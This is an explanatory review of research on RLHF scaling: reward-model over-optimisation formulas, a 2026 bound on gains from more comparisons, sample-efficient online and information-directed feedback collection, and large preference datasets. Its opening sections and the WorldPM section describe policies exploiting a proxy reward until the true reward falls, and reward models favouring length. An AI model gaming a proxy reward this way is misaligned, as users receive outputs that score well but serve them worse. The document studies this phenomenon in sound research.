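$$\text{best-of-N: } d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it later. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. With best-of-N sampling, the gain peaks at 1 when the divergence is 4 nats (about 150 responses) and returns to zero at 16 nats. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak and moves it to 16 nats. A better reward model therefore raises the peak gain and lets the policy move further before the true reward falls.

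More comparisons gave a higher true reward and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and beyond that they all improved. Training four times on the same comparisons did not raise the true reward at all, while four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially. On Choi and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, by contrast, longer training on the same 500 answers helped more than collecting another 500. Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model, but could not find one for the amount of data.

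A penalty on divergence made the policy stop moving sooner but did not raise the true reward at any given distance. Collecting fresh answers during training looks more promising in theory. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$. With $\alpha$ at 1, $\beta$ at 0.25 and $d$ at 4, four rounds would raise the gain from 2.6 to 4.0. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and did not test it.

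Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward.

### The square root of a logarithm

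A formula for the amount of data came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence limit of $K$,

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

The smaller of the two holds the policy back. Extra comparisons are wasted if the policy is barely allowed to move, and a loose limit risks over-optimisation if there are few comparisons. The limit should therefore grow in step with $\ln M$, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising it by only about 0.7 nats.

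The proof describes a simplified world. Every possible response has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Somebody picks the $M$ pairs without knowing any rewards or which prompt will come up later. The policy sees the answers and the prompt, then chooses a suitable response. The argument goes as follows:

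1. The $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses. The answers reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average.
2. At best, the policy picks the best suitable response among those that people compared, of which there are at most $2pM$ on average.
3. Let $Z$ be the amount by which that response beats the average, or zero if it doesn't. For any positive $t$, the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the average of $Z$ is at most $\ln(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice of $t$ turns this into $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.
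4. Suppose the starting policy chooses without regard to reward. A policy within $K$ nats of it can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much it knows. Picking the best of $N$ responses uses roughly $\ln N$ nats, so $K$ nats allow a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses.

To show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues take $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once, which gives a complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, they can rank 774 responses. If all of these suit the prompt and the divergence limit is loose, the best one lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a ceiling of 5.2 for any policy. The gap stays modest because both values grow with the square root of a logarithm, and the logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is half that of $2M$. The ceiling is therefore higher by a factor of only about $\sqrt 2$ when $M$ is very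 large.

### Testing the formula

In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the teacher. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Aouad and colleagues split the responses to each prompt into 300 separate pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on subsets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. They then tested best-of-$N$ sampling on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest true reward at any $N$.

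They fitted several curves to the results, each with an adjustable starting point and slope. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that a curve explains:

| Reward model and answers | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, error-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

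With error-free answers, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ also explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 97.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Results were similar when the software gave more weight to high-scoring responses instead of keeping only the best one. This weighting imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty.

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but it distinguishes less clearly between $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$. The $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve predicted significantly better for the two larger models with error-free answers, but not for the smallest. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range and would separate only with far more data. The next 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add as much as the first if gains follow $\ln M$, but about three quarters as much if they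 follow $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

In the noisy condition, the teacher sampled each answer with the Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels, and gains still grew slowly. If those changes had been random flips, the flip-rate formula would make 300,000 answers equivalent to about 32,000 correct ones. This lowers $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 3.6 to 3.2, so noise reduces the gain much less than it reduces the effective amount of data.

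The proof doesn't fully explain why the formula fits. In its simplified setting, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, yet the reward models in the experiment scored new responses to new prompts, which they could only do by generalising from similar text. True rewards were also not normally distributed on any of the four prompts that the team examined. The results are good evidence that gains grow slowly, but weaker evidence for the proof's explanation.

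Aouad and colleagues also chose $N$ by looking at the true reward, which a developer cannot see, and a developer who guesses the stopping point wrongly would get less from the same comparisons. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore shows the gain from adding comparisons on new prompts, and adding more on the same prompts may help less.

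### Why the gain grows so slowly when the error falls so fast

Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\ln M$ from 6.4 to 12.6 and $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from 2.5 to 3.6. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, it would rise by about 40%. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take $600^4$, or about 130 billion, comparisons.

Under the square-root law for reward models, 500 times the data cuts the estimation error by a factor of 22. This looks like a much larger gain, but the two results measure different things. Zhu and colleagues bounded the error in a learned reward that depends on a fixed list of features. The best possible behaviour is then fixed, and the policy's shortfall from it shrinks towards zero as data grows. Aouad and colleagues ask how far above average the policy's responses can be, and in their setting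 there is always a better response that is rarer.

If true rewards were known exactly, the best of 100 random responses would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean reward, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. So even without estimation error, a hundred times as many candidates would add only 1.4 standard deviations.

Both effects appear in the noisy version of the proof. With 300,000 comparisons, each of the 774 responses takes part in 773 of them, so random error in its share of wins is at most about two percentage points. More comparisons shrink this error and also allow more responses to be compared. Reducing the error soon stops mattering because the ranking is already good enough, and adding responses brings in better ones only slowly.

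### Matching 200,000 answers with fewer than 20,000

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) had already given reasons for pessimism. When a policy with 9 billion parameters was trained on over 200,000 prompts, its reward-model score kept rising, but its results in mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off. This is weak evidence about the value of more feedback, because the prompts added no new judgements of which responses are better, and the policy was only training longer against the same reward model.

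*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise found that raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% worsened performance. It attributes this to a scarcity of high-quality prompts.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, changed how the answers are collected. They trained Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, in four ways:

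- **Offline:** the starting model writes all the responses, the reward model learns from the answers, and the policy trains last.
- **Periodic:** the same procedure restarts after every 25,600 answers, with the latest policy writing the new responses.
- **Online:** the reward model and the policy both change after every 64 answers.
- **Information-directed:** online training in which a model of uncertainty also chooses which responses to compare.

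The last method needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. At the 25 cents estimated earlier for judging a chatbot response, that would cut the labour cost from about $50,000 to $5,000. However, people would have to be available throughout training. Training would pause while they judged each batch of 64, which would take one person about an hour.

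All the feedback in the experiment came from a reward model rather than from people. The reward model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, and the software then drew a choice with the Bradley-Terry probability. The same reward model also judged the final win rates on 1,000 new prompts. The tenfold reduction in feedback therefore applies to learning this reward model's preferences, and real annotators may be less consistent or may care about qualities that its scores don't reflect. Asghari and colleagues also chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

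### What each ingredient contributes

Frequent updates let the policy generate better responses for the next comparison. Both periodic and online training did much better than offline training with the same number of answers, without specially chosen questions.

Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a while, with the win rate falling sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small constant, $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. When the policy has written response $Y$ and the software compares it with $Y'$, training changes the probability of $Y$ in proportion to

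$$P(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

Suppose the reward model gives $Y$ a 60% chance of winning. Without the nudge, training pushes $Y$ up with a weight of 0.10 and $Y'$ down with the same weight. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the weights become 0.11 and 0.09. A plausible reason this helps is that pushing a response down moves probability to other text, some of which may be worse, while pushing one up favours text the model already writes. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but both gave lower win rates.

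The reward model was also necessary. The best version without one, which trained the policy directly on the answers, did somewhat better than offline training but clearly worse than the online method. A reward model probably helps partly because it can score responses nobody has compared. In each step, the online method also trained the policy on 64 additional prompts, using only the reward model's scores.

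Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model to represent uncertainty. Each combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the answers. The networks' outputs become similar where there are many relevant answers, and elsewhere the random parts keep them different. The networks increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The software requests a preference for the pair on which the 100 networks disagree most about the winner. Christiano and colleagues used the same rule on robots and Atari games, but with three networks. When a prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the rule selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral". The networks disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a preference between those two would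 give the reward model almost no information about meaning.

The online method chose two of the 16 responses at random for each question, so comparing it with the information-directed method shows the combined effect of the uncertainty model and the choice of questions. They raised the win rate considerably. On control tasks, similar rules often gave little or no benefit, and the larger set of networks used here may partly explain the difference. Another possible reason is that all 16 candidates come from the current policy, so the rule can't select questions about behaviour the policy no longer produces.

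### The thousandfold saving is a projection

Asghari and colleagues also expect a million answers to their method to match a billion offline. They fitted the curve

$$\text{win rate} = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each method, where $n$ is the number of answers and $a$ and $b$ are adjustable. The experiments stopped at 200,000 answers. The projection therefore extends the information-directed curve fivefold and the offline curve 5,000-fold, and it assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%.

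If one method has a larger exponent $b$, its advantage keeps growing with the number of answers. A tenfold saving at 20,000 answers and a thousandfold saving at a million imply an exponent about 2.2 times as large as the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million answers would be about 230-fold, so small errors in the fit change the projection greatly. The tenfold figure is much more reliable because it was measured within the range of the experiment.

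### From finding information to finding good responses

The work grew out of an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model, which picked the best of 100 responses. The answers again came from a program. Their most successful way of choosing questions was double Thompson sampling:

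1. The language model writes 100 responses to a prompt.
2. The software picks one of ten reward networks at random and takes the response that this network scores highest.
3. It picks a network at random again and takes that network's favourite, repeating until the second response differs from the first. After 30 failed attempts, it takes a response at random.

Double Thompson sampling asks for a comparison between two responses that could each plausibly be the best. It needed about a tenth as many answers to match the win rate achieved with 30,000 randomly chosen questions. It clearly beat a method that favoured high-scoring responses but did not estimate uncertainty.

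An alternative rule, infomax, selected the pair of responses on which the networks' predictions differed most. It did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor. If two bad responses differ in an unfamiliar way, the networks' predictions about them may differ widely, but learning which one is preferred won't help find a good response.

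The 2026 method nevertheless uses a rule very similar to infomax. The difference is probably that its policy improves during training, so most of the 16 candidates are fairly good and information about them is useful. In 2024, every candidate came from the same unimproved model.

All the win-rate curves in the 2024 experiment eventually flattened. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the reward networks. The flattening may also be partly due to training the networks on only the latest 3,200 answers, a cap much like the one in Christiano and colleagues' Atari runs.

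Extending the idea to the whole language model was harder. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) explains that the exact range of plausible rewards is too hard to compute for networks of this size, and that a set of plausible rewards doesn't easily turn into a model that writes text. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews other methods, which add an exploration bonus to the policy's training objective. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing questions for language models reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

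### Why the two results of 2026 are compatible

The square root of $\ln M$ suggests that ten times the data brings very little, while Asghari and colleagues report a method that seems to make each answer as useful as ten. The two results are compatible because Aouad and colleagues assume that someone chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, as in offline training. Information-directed training uses every earlier answer to decide what to ask next, and Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

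Large savings in data are easier to achieve when the gain grows slowly, because a small improvement in performance is then equivalent to many more comparisons. Under the proof's simplifying assumptions, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 11%. A method that gained 11% more from 20,000 comparisons would therefore match the original method's gain from 200,000, using 90% less data.

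If rewards really were independent, the formula would still limit gains however cleverly the pairs were chosen. Suppose a person who never errs compares each new response with the best one so far, as in root comparison. After 300,000 comparisons, this finds the best of 300,001 responses, which lies about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 774. But 300,000 comparisons can't involve more than 600,000 responses, so the ceiling of 5.2 standard deviations remains.

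Real responses are not independent. If people prefer clear explanations on one prompt, they will probably prefer them on others, so a policy that learns this writes clearer explanations on later prompts too. Good responses are then more common among its next 16 than among 16 from the starting model. Online training can exploit this improvement, which the simplified world rules out. How the gain then grows with $M$ is an open question, since no comparable proof covers this case and the measured curve ends at 200,000 answers.

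### Millions of comparisons

Preference datasets now contain tens of millions of pairs, though people labelled few of these specifically as preference data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built 15 million pairs from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, counting the response with more net votes as the better one. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

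On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as fluent answers that miss the question, prediction loss followed a power law, falling as the amount of data grew for models of every size. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, only the largest model improved consistently. On tests of people's or AI judges' general preferences, no model kept improving with more data.

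Style was part of the trouble, because the models learned very early that longer responses tend to get more votes. They soon judged 82% of pairs correctly when the longer response had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. Most of the remaining training went into learning these exceptions, on which accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. As the models relied less on length, they did worse with judges that prefer long answers. When the 72-billion-parameter model chose among 256 responses, its results on Alpaca Eval, a test whose AI judge favours length, peaked after 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, its results improved until 10 million. Whether more data appears to help can therefore depend on the judge.

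Votes are most useful when purpose-made comparisons are scarce. The team trained the 72-billion-parameter model on three smaller collections of comparisons, with and without training it on the votes first. On one programming test, the votes raised accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% with 7,000 comparisons, from 67.3% to 70.2% with 100,000, and from 72.2% to 73.5% with 800,000. The collections differ in more than size, but the shrinking benefit fits the pattern on simulated robots, where better training methods help most when there is little feedback.

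The quality of the labels matters at least as much as their number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after checking. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data did not improve on the initial reward model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outscore the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back raised the final average score from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of those labels were probably wrong.

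*Skywork-Reward-V2* also found that filtering by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. In a separate test, the gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good response should contain, and 3.2 when they followed a detailed procedure and could use search engines and AI assistants to check facts and run code.
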